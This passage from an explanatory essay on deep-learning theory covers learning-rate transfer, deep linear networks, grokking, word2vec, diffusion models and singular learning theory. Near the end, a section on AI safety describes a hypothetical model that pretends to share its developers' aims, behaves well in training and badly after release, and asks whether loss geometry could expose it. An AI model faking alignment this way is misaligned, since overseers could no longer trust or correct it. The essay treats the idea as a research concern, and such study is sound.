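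- It assumes that changes to the weights line up fully with the activity they act on, which never quite happens.
- It keeps the dataset the same size, whereas developers usually give larger models more data.

Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain its practical success. It describes what happens as width approaches infinity, but copying a learning rate from a small model works only if the best value settles quickly as width grows, at widths that take little compute to train. They cite evidence that a few statistics of the loss's curvature settle quickly under muP and approximately determine the best settings. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer, but that proof covers only networks without nonlinearities.

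### Correcting for finite width

One way to close the gap is to calculate how much a finite network differs from the infinite one. Roberts and Yaida's textbook, based on research with Boris Hanin, does this for networks near the lazy limit. They write each statistic of the network as its infinite-width value, plus a correction proportional to 1/n, plus smaller terms in 1/n² and so on.

Each layer adds to the deviation, so its size depends on the ratio of depth to width. For a plain network with 8 layers of 800 neurons, the ratio is 0.01, and the first correction should be enough. With 8 layers of 16 neurons, it is 0.5, and the later terms may matter almost as much as the first. In the corrected theory, K also changes slightly during training, as it did in Jacot and colleagues' narrower networks, so a finite network learns some features even near the lazy limit. But the theory starts from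 frozen features and adds small corrections, so it is poorly suited to a network whose features change completely.

Many theorists believe that real networks are rough, finite versions of infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Weather forecasters similarly divide the atmosphere into a grid because they can't calculate the air's motion at every point. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. If the hypothesis is right, width and depth are like the fineness of the grid, and making a network smaller saves computation but usually makes it worse, without giving it any special ability.

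An experiment by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained four-layer language models with widths from 256 to 32,768 under muP, using the same settings for every model. Wider models did at least as well as narrower ones at almost every point in training, though they ran only one seed for each width. Under the standard scheme, wider models sometimes did worse because the settings suited them badly.

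For this reason, a small network that beats a large one would not be enough to refute the hypothesis. Simon and colleagues say one would have to show that finite size brings a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way. This is hard to show, because a defender can always suggest that some untried change to the infinite network would provide the same benefit. Simon and colleagues accept that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely, let alone proved it.

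It is also unclear which infinite network a real one approximates. In a deep residual network, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Theorists can scale these corrections by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, and transformers approach qualitatively different solutions in the two cases. The limit also depends on whether the amount of data is fixed. An infinitely wide network can fit every example in a fixed dataset perfectly, so it can't show how loss depends on model size. Theorists who want to explain scaling laws therefore usually let the data and the model grow together.

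### From a learning rate to behaviour

Nguyen counts infinite-width theory among the few frameworks in deep learning that make reliable predictions far beyond the cases already tested. This seems fair for learning rates, despite the caveats. But the learning rate is a setting that developers choose, and knowing the best value barely helps them predict what the trained model will do.

In the GPT-3 experiment, settings found on a 40-million-weight model were good enough to use on one 168 times its size, yet the smaller model was a much worse language model. Copying settings is useful only if the best settings stop changing with width well before the network's function does, since otherwise there would be no point in training the larger network. Yang and colleagues recognise as a theoretical puzzle that the settings stop changing first, and they could not explain it. The success of muP is therefore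 no evidence that a network's behaviour can be predicted in the same way.

Even if the Discretization Hypothesis is true, a developer could use the infinite limit to predict a model's answers only if the model were wide enough to be close to that limit and someone could calculate the limit's behaviour. For lazy networks, the calculation is kernel regression. For rich networks, a theorist must also work out how the features change during training, because the features determine the kernel K at every step.

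## Predicting which features and algorithms a network learns

Theorists have worked out how features change during training in only a few kinds of network, most of them small or simplified. For these networks, they can derive what the network learns as well as how accurate it becomes. Whether a derivation counts as a prediction depends on what people already knew when they did it, and on whether it uses any numbers taken from the trained network.

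### Strong correlations first

The simplest case is a deep linear network, which is an ordinary network with its nonlinearities removed. With one hidden layer, its output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weight matrices. A single matrix equal to their product would give the same output, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

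Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the task into modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the correct outputs, and its strength s measures the correlation between the two. If the network is learning the properties of living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

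Suppose a mode passes through a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second. The network has learned the mode when the product ab equals s, so the loss is (s − ab)²/2. Liang and Montúfar studied the same kind of loss at large learning rates, where it can lead to chaos. At small learning rates the slope for a is proportional to b, and the slope for b is proportional to a. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab grows according to

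du/dt = 2ηu(s − u)

While u is tiny, both weights are tiny and each holds back the other, so the network seems to learn nothing. But u is growing exponentially at a rate proportional to s, and it slows down only as it approaches s. The whole S-shaped curve is

u(t) = s e^(2ηst) / (e^(2ηst) − 1 + s/u₀)

If two modes have strengths 2 and 0.5, both start at u₀ = 0.001, and the learning rate η is 0.001, the network learns half of the strong mode after about 1,900 steps and half of the weak one after about 6,200. At step 2,450 it has learned 90 per cent of the strong mode but only 2 per cent of the weak one. The loss therefore falls, plateaus and falls again. A linear network with no hidden layer would learn half of each mode after about 690 steps.

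The theory also predicts which features the network learns. If the network has fewer hidden neurons than there are modes, it keeps only the strongest modes, one per hidden neuron.

The exact formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights line up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues found that it remained a good approximation when the weights started out small and random. It also roughly matched how a nonlinear network learned the properties of 32 items arranged in a family tree, though they warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

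Researchers had seen plateaus and sudden drops in simulations before the theory explained them. They had also seen that networks, like children, learn broad distinctions before fine ones. According to *Neural networks* (2023), psychologists were modelling this with nonlinear networks by 2004, and the analysis of linear networks that explained it came in 2019. The theory's new prediction was that learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. This rule has no fitted constants, and simulations could have shown it to be wrong.

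### An algorithm found before the theory

A deep linear network can't learn addition on a clock, because the answer jumps back to zero when the hand completes a turn. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers trained on tasks of this kind often soon get every training example right but do badly on new ones until long afterwards, when their accuracy on new examples rises sharply. Researchers call this grokking.

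In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network quickly got all the training sums right, but it learned the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

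They then worked out its algorithm from the weights. The network turns a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It adds the angles for a and b using the trigonometry taught in schools:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The sine has a matching formula. The network then gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), which reach their maximum of 1 when c is correct.

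One frequency is not enough in practice. For 100 + 50 with k = 1, the right answer, 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. The network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each frequency has equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the others slightly improved its performance. This is strong evidence that Nanda and colleagues had found the algorithm the network used. They also showed that the algorithm developed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy, which came as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Two measures based on the frequencies changed smoothly before the jump, but calculating them required knowing which frequencies the trained network used.

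No one had derived this algorithm in advance, but later proofs showed that training should favour it. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani et al., 2023) showed that the Fourier solution, which is built from these sines and cosines, has the largest possible margin for weights of a given overall size. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer. Other theorists had already proved that training drives certain networks towards the largest margin if it continues long enough. Together, the two results explain why training might end at this algorithm, but not what happens before it does.

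*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) went further by describing the course of training in two-layer networks whose weights start very small. Most neurons are dormant at first and slowly turn towards a useful direction. Then one grows rapidly, the network gains a feature, and the loss drops. For clock addition in networks whose neurons square their inputs, the paper derived that the Fourier features appear in order of the size of their coefficients, largest first. Deep linear networks learn their modes in a similar order.

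The random starting weights may also affect which features a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket mechanism" to explain how particular features emerge in a two-layer network. The name refers to parts of a network that happen to start with favourable weights. If the explanation is right, a theorist could predict that a network will use Fourier features but would need the random seed to know which ones.

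The architecture and training settings also affect which algorithm a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that simple feedforward networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock (56 for a 113-hour clock). One-layer transformers use far fewer, and different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. So one can't work out the algorithm from the task alone, and a proof about one architecture may not apply to another. Encouragingly, though, *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a small number of Fourier features in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one after another.

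A better test is whether the explanation extends to tasks that nobody has examined. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) took a step in this direction by studying how networks learn other mathematical operations with a similar structure, such as reordering a list several times in succession. But it generalised an algorithm that people had already found, rather than deriving one from the learning rule. Many other tasks may have no neat formula to generalise. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that even some other kinds of clock arithmetic have no known analytical algorithm.

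### Features calculated from word counts

The mathematics of deep linear networks also applies to a model that people have used on ordinary text. Word2vec, introduced in 2013, learns a list of numbers for each word, called its embedding. Training gives words similar embeddings if they often occur near each other. Although word2vec is not trained to complete analogies, its embeddings can be used to do so, because the difference between the embeddings of "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those of "man" and "woman".

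Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, calculated such embeddings from word counts. They replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate when the embeddings are small, and weighted the word pairs so that common words like "the" would not dominate. Training then amounts to approximating a large table, with one entry for each pair of words:

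M = (P − Q) / ½(P + Q)

P is how often the two words occur near each other, and Q is how often they would by chance. If they would occur together once in a million pairs by chance but actually do so three times, M is 1. M is 0 for unrelated words and −2 for words that never occur together.

The model learns the strongest pattern in the table first, then the next strongest, each along the same kind of S-shaped curve as before. It stops when the embeddings are full, and embeddings of 200 numbers can hold at most 200 patterns. Karkada and colleagues did not need to assume that the data were uncorrelated or that the weights started out aligned, but they acknowledge that their argument for random starting weights is not yet a rigorous proof.

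They tested the theory on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000. The first three patterns concerned biography, government and geography in both the simplified model and real word2vec. Embeddings calculated directly from the table, without training, completed 66.3 per cent of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0 per cent for word2vec and 50.6 per cent for the best earlier method of this kind.

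This is a first-principles prediction by a strict standard. The calculation uses only the text and the training settings, and took about ten minutes on one modest graphics card, which Karkada and colleagues say is often faster than training. People had known for years that word2vec could complete analogies, so the theory explains that ability in hindsight. But it also predicts thousands of embeddings that no one had chosen in advance, and the agreement persisted in further experiments with different text and settings.

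The theory also gives some idea of which analogies will work. The difference between a verb's past tense and its participle, for instance, depends mostly on a few strong patterns, while many weaker ones add noise. Karkada and colleagues found that the ratio of signal to noise roughly predicted how well the model did on each type of analogy.

However, they needed particular weights for the word pairs. For other weights, they don't know in general which patterns the model learns, and the general problem is NP-hard. The patterns also become harder to interpret as they get weaker. Around the hundredth pattern, the closest words included "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "oregon", which have no obvious theme. The mathematics gives a direction in the space of embeddings, but a person still has to look at the nearby words to decide whether it means "geography" or nothing in particular.

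Several researchers are trying to extend this approach to language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the equations of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model that predicts the next word, and finds that concepts emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training text. The exact formulas require squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy. Under one weighting of the squared error, the model learns all the patterns at the same time, so the rule that models learn the strongest patterns first does not hold for every loss. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also traces the arrangement of concepts inside models to the statistics of language. Neither paper derives the features of a full-sized transformer.

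### Predicting a picture from its noise

Wang and colleagues' formula for diffusion models uses only summary statistics of the training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, used the training images themselves and the network's architecture to predict individual generated images.

Kamb and Ganguli set out to explain why diffusion models produce new images. A model that met its training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so something must prevent real models from reaching the optimum. They considered convolutional networks, which have two relevant limitations. Each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it, and the network applies the same rule at every position.

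One can calculate the best possible denoiser with these two limitations. It compares the noisy patch p around each pixel with every patch q in the training images, wherever it occurs, and gives it a weight proportional to

exp(−‖p − rq‖² / 2v)

Here r measures how much the original image has faded at that stage, v is the variance of the noise, and ‖p − rq‖² is the squared difference between the patches. The denoiser moves the pixel towards the weighted average of the central pixels of the training patches. If there are only two candidate patches, with squared differences of 1 and 3, the closer one gets 88 per cent of the weight when v is 0.5 and more than 99.99 per cent when v has fallen to 0.1. Each part of the picture therefore gradually settles on one training patch, but distant parts can settle on patches from different images.

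For example, if the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image, a perfect model can produce only those two, but the local theory with 3×3-pixel patches allows a huge number of black and white patterns, as long as each pixel has the same colour as most of its patch.

Kamb and Ganguli compared the images that the theory and trained networks produced from the same starting noise, measuring agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. On each of four sets of small images, the better of two architectures had a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96. For the best network on CIFAR-10, the theory had a median of 0.95, compared with 0.42 for a theory in which the model memorises its training images.

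The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Some networks trained on pictures of clothes generated trousers with three legs, and the theory often produced the same trousers from the same noise. In the final stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg forms on one side of the picture without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. People already knew that image generators get the number of limbs wrong, but the theory can predict which noise will lead to such a mistake.

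The theory's main weakness is the patch size, which shrinks as the image forms. Kamb and Ganguli chose the size that best matched the trained network at each stage, and they say they cannot predict it beforehand. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still treats patch size as a number to be specified. So the theory derives the form of the answer from the architecture and the data, but it is partly fitted to the networks it describes. The calculation requires no training, but it has to search the patches of the training images at every stage, which takes a lot of computation for a large dataset.

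The theory has other gaps. On photographs of faces, one architecture better matched a different version of the theory, which compares each pixel only with training pixels at the same position. That architecture has access to the whole image, so it can determine each pixel's position, but it apparently didn't do so on the other datasets. Agreement between the theory and this network also fell from 0.90 to 0.81 when the network generated images in 20 steps instead of 150, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the drop.

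Most importantly, many modern image generators use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their theory on such a network, the median r² fell to 0.77, though memorisation did much worse at 0.48. This test was in one way fairer, because they reused the patch sizes from a different network and fitted nothing to this one. In many cases the network seemed to turn the patchwork that the theory predicted into a recognisable object. The theory does not explain this step, which is what someone would want to understand in a more capable model.

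### Why these theories do not yet combine

Each of these theories avoids a difficulty of analysing large language models. Deep linear networks and word2vec have no nonlinearity between their layers. The theories of clock addition deal with a tiny network and a task whose complete data fit in a table. The diffusion theory assumes that training finds the best solution the architecture allows, so it does not need to track how the weights change during training.

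Theorists are trying to put the difficulties back one at a time. For example, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyses ReLU networks by building on linear modules, and other theorists have solved simplified models of attention. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework has emerged for networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs. Theorists therefore have to simplify each new architecture or task in a way that keeps what matters, which is hard to identify before seeing what the network learns.

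The data may be an even greater obstacle. A table of word-pair counts is enough for word2vec because its loss depends on the text only through those counts. A transformer predicts each word from everything before it, which may be thousands of words. Most passages of that length occur only once, so no table of counts could serve the same purpose. A theorist would need a much shorter description of language that still contained whatever the model learns from it.

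Clock addition shows how difficult it is to predict an algorithm before training. The task has a simple and exact structure, and mathematicians had understood sines and cosines for centuries. Yet researchers found the algorithm by analysing a trained network. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which studies sums of several numbers, still says that it is hard to explain in theory how transformers and large language models perform such addition. Publishing the algorithm for an unfamiliar task before anyone had trained a network on it would be a more convincing success.

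## Singular learning theory and sudden changes during training

Theorists explained the stepwise learning of deep linear networks and the apparently sudden jump in grokking with separate mathematics. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, is much more general. It describes how much of the space of possible weights gives a nearly optimal result, without modelling the path that training takes. Theorists can use this to calculate when a Bayesian learner should switch from one solution to another.

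### Why counting weights fails

Statisticians call a model regular if each setting of its weights gives a different function and a small change in any direction has a noticeable effect. A straight line fitted to data is regular, because changing its slope or height always gives a different line. Models that are not regular are singular.

Neural networks are singular, because many of the functions they compute can each come from a continuous range of weights. For example, multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the example of a "dead" neuron, whose input is always negative. Its output is always 0, so the weights out of it can take any value without changing the function.

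Networks with far more weights than training examples often do well on new data, although classical statistics predicts that they should do very badly. It estimates a model's performance on new data from its number of weights. For a regular model with d weights and n training examples, the expected loss on new examples is about d/(2n) above the best achievable.

SLT replaces the number of weights with a quantity called the learning coefficient. Take the best weights in some region, and let the excess loss be the amount by which the loss at nearby weights is higher. Then measure the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose excess loss is below some small number ε. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks like

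V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant, though in some models there is also a factor involving log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It has nothing to do with the Lyapunov exponent, which has the same symbol.

If there is one weight and the excess loss is w², the nearly optimal weights lie between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum, the length is 2ε^¼, and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. In a regular model with d weights, each of the d directions contributes 1/2, so λ is d/2.

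A direction in weight space that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example with two weights and an excess loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the nearly optimal weights form a strip and λ is 1/2, as if the model had only one weight.

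A low λ means that the weights don't have to be very precise, which is a form of simplicity in SLT. With enough data, the expected excess loss on new examples is about λ/n instead of d/(2n). This can be far smaller if the weights can move in many directions without changing the loss, so a network with a billion weights may be effectively quite simple.

### When one solution overtakes another

SLT is about Bayesian learning, which updates a probability for every setting of the weights instead of moving from one setting to another as gradient descent does. The probabilities before any data arrive are called the prior. After n examples, they become the posterior, in which each setting's probability is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on the examples. The loss has to be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the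 data.

To find the probability of a whole region, one adds up these values over all the weights in it. The region's free energy, F, is the negative logarithm of the total, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

A rough argument gives the formula for F. The factor e^(−nL) stays near its peak only where the excess loss is less than about 1/n. By the definition of λ, the volume of such weights is roughly n^(−λ). The total is therefore about e^(−nL) n^(−λ), where L is now the lowest loss in the region, and taking the negative logarithm gives

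F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe proved this under technical conditions, with smaller terms that the rough argument leaves out. The first part penalises poor predictions and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly. A simple solution can therefore have a lower total penalty than a more accurate one until there are enough examples.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.08 and a coefficient of 25. With 1,000 examples, F is about 135 for A and 253 for B (using the natural logarithm and ignoring the smaller terms), so A is overwhelmingly more probable. They are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, where 0.02n = 20 log n. At 9,000 examples A is about 8 times as probable as B, but at 9,300 B is about 26 times as probable as A.

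The preferred solution stays the same for thousands of examples, then switches within a few hundred. Researchers call this switch a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. If we ignore the smaller terms, a switch to a solution with lower loss must also raise λ, because a solution that was both more accurate and simpler would have been preferred from the start.

### A toy model with an exact answer

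Testing the formula requires a network whose solutions and coefficients are known. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) used a tiny network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced the year before. It takes six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. It has 18 parameters, made up of two weights for each input and six offsets. Each input's two weights can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet.

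In good solutions, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. Five arrows may form a pentagon while the sixth input has no effect on the output, or all six may form a hexagon. The loss is 0.06874 for the pentagon and 0.04819 for the hexagon.

Rotating the hexagon doesn't affect the output, but every other small change does, so the other 17 directions contribute 1/2 each and λ is 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its offset can also vary without changing the loss, which frees three more directions and reduces λ to 7.

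Chen and colleagues included one of the smaller terms in the free energy, which arises because the prior makes the hexagon's larger weights less probable. The theory then predicts that the hexagon will overtake the pentagon at 601 examples. When they sampled weights from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Without the extra term, the prediction would have been about 445, so the simple formula can be quite inaccurate with only a few hundred examples.

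This is a first-principles prediction, but it is about Bayesian learning. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the hexagon should be about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon with 1,000 examples. But when they trained the same network on that many examples by stochastic gradient descent, they never saw it switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the switch may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

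Chen and colleagues did see other switches, such as one from a square to a pentagon. The loss stayed level at values that matched the known polygons and then dropped suddenly, while the estimated λ rose. This supports the idea that the same solutions matter in both gradient descent and Bayesian learning. They propose that every switch during gradient descent has a Bayesian counterpart. Their calculations supported this for most of the switches they saw but were inconclusive for two. Even if the proposal is right, it only restricts which switches can happen, so we couldn't use it to predict when gradient descent will make one, or whether it will.

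### Stages in small transformers

Nobody can list all the solutions of a larger network, so researchers estimate λ repeatedly during training and look for changes. This is part of developmental interpretability, an attempt to understand a network's internal mechanisms by watching them form.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided its training into stages at the points where estimated λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

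| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to continue repeated sequences |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

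Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier in the text. The heads from the third and fourth stages together form an induction circuit. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, the circuit helps predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, at first ignored the examples in its input, then learned to infer a linear rule from them. Later its predictions kept improving for ordinary inputs but got worse for unusually large ones. The estimated λ fell during these later stages. A developer who looked only at the loss would have missed the deterioration.

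In both cases the experimenters detected the transitions but did not calculate beforehand which stages would occur or when. A change in λ doesn't reveal what has changed in the network, so they had to find that out with other tests. But the method can be used without already knowing the mechanism, unlike the measures that Nanda and colleagues used for clock addition. It also divided training in similar ways when Hoogland and colleagues used different seeds.

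The stages in which λ fell are a problem for the theory, because the usual Bayesian switch increases λ. The free-energy formula allows λ to fall if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same coefficient to study grokking as a choice between different valleys of the loss.

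### How the data shape a network

More recent work tries to connect particular parts of a network to particular patterns in its data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how some property φ of a Bayesian learner would change if a little more of one kind of text were mixed into the training data. They call the rate of change a susceptibility and show that, suitably scaled, it equals

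χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on the added text minus the loss on the ordinary data, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. Adding a small proportion h of the new text multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by about e^(−nhΔL). Settings that do badly on the new text become less probable, so if φ tends to be high there, its average falls.

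The formula requires many slightly altered copies of the network, but no retraining. For an attention head, φ is the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights change. The head probably helps to predict a certain token if the alterations that raise the overall loss also make the network worse at predicting that token, and probably hinders that prediction if they make the network better at it.

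Baker and colleagues tried this on a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, and looked for the main patterns in the results. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for all the heads and concerned where words begin and end. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the heads in the induction circuit from all the others. The result was the same in all four training runs they examined.

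Other researchers had already found the induction circuit in this model, so this was a good check of the method but not a discovery. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and found hundreds of patterns in its data. Both studies examined models that had already been trained.

*Patterning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of choosing training data so that a network develops a desired structure. Susceptibilities suit this problem because they relate changes in the data to changes in parts of the network. The paper also uses λ as a target, since Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest λ when several have the same loss. This approach is closer to prediction than identifying circuits is, because researchers can change the data and check whether the expected structure appears.

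### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

One objection to SLT is that it describes Bayesian learning, whereas large neural networks are trained by gradient descent. The Bayesian posterior includes every good solution, even those that gradient descent would struggle to reach from its starting weights. In SLT, sudden changes happen as the number of examples grows, but in ordinary training they happen as the number of steps grows, often on a fixed dataset.

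The free-energy formula also contains no learning rate. But Cohen and colleagues found that the learning rate limits how sharp a region training can stay in, so it must affect which solutions gradient descent can reach. SLT starts from a different procedure, not from the description of training that Simon and colleagues want a theory to start from.

Hoogland acknowledges the gap, but replies that a theory of gradient descent is very hard to develop, so it makes sense to study an idealised Bayesian learner and check whether the predictions also hold for real networks. This approach is reasonable, but a proof about Bayesian learning can't replace an experiment with gradient descent. In the toy model, the Bayesian theory was better at identifying the solutions than at predicting which one training would reach.

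### What the estimates measure

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for simple models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives limits on how large it can be at certain difficult points, but these are still limits for small networks, not exact values for large ones. For a transformer, researchers have to estimate it from altered copies of the trained network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual formula:

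estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the copies − loss of the original)

The number β controls how strongly the sampling method avoids high losses. Another setting pulls the copies back towards the original weights.

The one-weight case shows why this works. If the excess loss is aw²/2, the average excess loss of the copies is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2 whatever the curvature a. A steeper valley raises the loss at any given distance from the bottom but also keeps the copies closer to it, and the two effects cancel. If the excess loss is proportional to w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4.

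This method requires the trained weights, so it gives a measurement, not a first-principles prediction. The measurement could still be useful, but there are reasons to doubt that it always measures the right thing. Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout training, even though λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, but they found that it gave stable results. Chen and colleagues sometimes got negative estimates with their standard settings, although the true λ can't be negative.

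Ji and colleagues examined the problem in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Without using SLT, they first disabled or altered parts of the model to learn how it matches opening and closing brackets, and identified 26 of its 144 components as part of the mechanism. They then compared each component's importance with the shape of the loss around its weights at 154 points in training.

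With standard settings, the sampling method changed each weight by several times its typical size, so the copies no longer made the same predictions as the original. Pulling the copies more strongly towards the original fixed this, but the estimates then depended almost entirely on the sampling method's assumptions. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the copies to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

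When they altered the weights in that region by about 2.5 per cent of their typical size, ordinary curvature alone predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04 per cent. So flat-bottomed valleys like w⁴, which the usual curvature calculation misses, made hardly any difference. Counting the directions that affect the loss didn't give a definite λ either, because the count kept growing as they included weaker and weaker directions.

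Some results were more favourable to SLT. Changes in total curvature tended to accompany changes in a component's importance, with a median correlation of 0.51, although much of this was due to a trend shared by the whole model. The ordinary sampling method also detected the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the more careful measures did. But the count of directions was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with the growing importance of the 26 components in the mechanism.

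At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components roughly in order of importance on artificial strings of brackets, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets. This is one model and one task, so it is too early to dismiss the estimates. Still, anyone who uses them to monitor a large model should check that the copies behave like the original.

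### Which functions count as simple

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that SLT can't fully explain why neural networks do well on new data, because SLT alone doesn't show which functions are simple. His objection would apply even if real training were Bayesian and λ were easy to calculate.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and always outputs 7 + w³. If the right answer is 7, the squared error is w⁶, so λ is 1/6. If the right answer is 0, the loss near the best weight has ordinary curvature and λ is 1/2. By this measure 7 is a simpler answer than 0, but only because of the formula chosen for the model. A learner with this bias would do well on problems where the answer is usually 7 and badly on others.

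The best reply is probably that neural networks are not written so arbitrarily. Hoogland compares λ to the length of a program. A network that ignores a neuron, for example, has more freedom in its weights and also does a simpler computation. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* similarly connects λ to minimum description length, which measures how simple something is by how briefly it can be described. If low λ usually goes with short programs, and short programs usually describe the world well, SLT would help explain why networks generalise.

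But making this reply means accepting part of the objection, because the connection between λ and short programs is an additional claim about neural networks that doesn't follow from the free-energy formula. Hoogland himself presents it as a hypothesis that the geometry of the loss reflects a network's algorithms. Skalse's objection matters less when λ is used to detect changes during training, since a measure can register a change without explaining why the new solution works.

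### Hopes for AI safety

Hoogland's case for SLT in AI safety starts from the observation that developers mostly make models safer with the same training methods they use to make them more capable, but with different data. If the data largely determine a model's values as well as its abilities, developers need to know how data shape what happens inside it. They can't learn this from the loss, because two models can reach the same loss by different means. They may not learn it from testing either, because a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims could behave well throughout training and badly after release.

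He hopes that the shape of the loss around a model's weights will show which algorithm the model has learned, and so distinguish the honest model from the deceptive one. In the longer term, he hopes that developers will choose data to produce a model with the values they want, as scientists can sometimes design materials with particular properties.

The experiments are still far from this. The clearest successes came from a network with 18 weights and language models with a few million, where researchers already knew much of what they were looking for. Ji and colleagues mention that others have applied SLT's measures to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight model that scores the outputs of other models. But nobody had independently worked out the mechanisms those measurements were supposed to reflect. None of the experiments described here predicted a model's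 goals.

Behaviour in unfamiliar situations is especially hard to predict. A susceptibility gives the first correction to a model's expected behaviour when the data change slightly, and Hoogland suggests that a few further corrections might be enough for larger changes. This could work if behaviour changes smoothly, but SLT predicts that learners can switch abruptly between solutions, and measurements around one solution may not reveal another. A model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm might also change abruptly, in a situation very different from anything in its training data.

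## Scaling laws that were fitted and scaling laws that were derived

Even when a network learns in sudden steps, its average loss usually falls smoothly as developers add weights, data or computing power. The fall is close to a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes in its simplest form as

L(C) = L∞ + A C^(−α)

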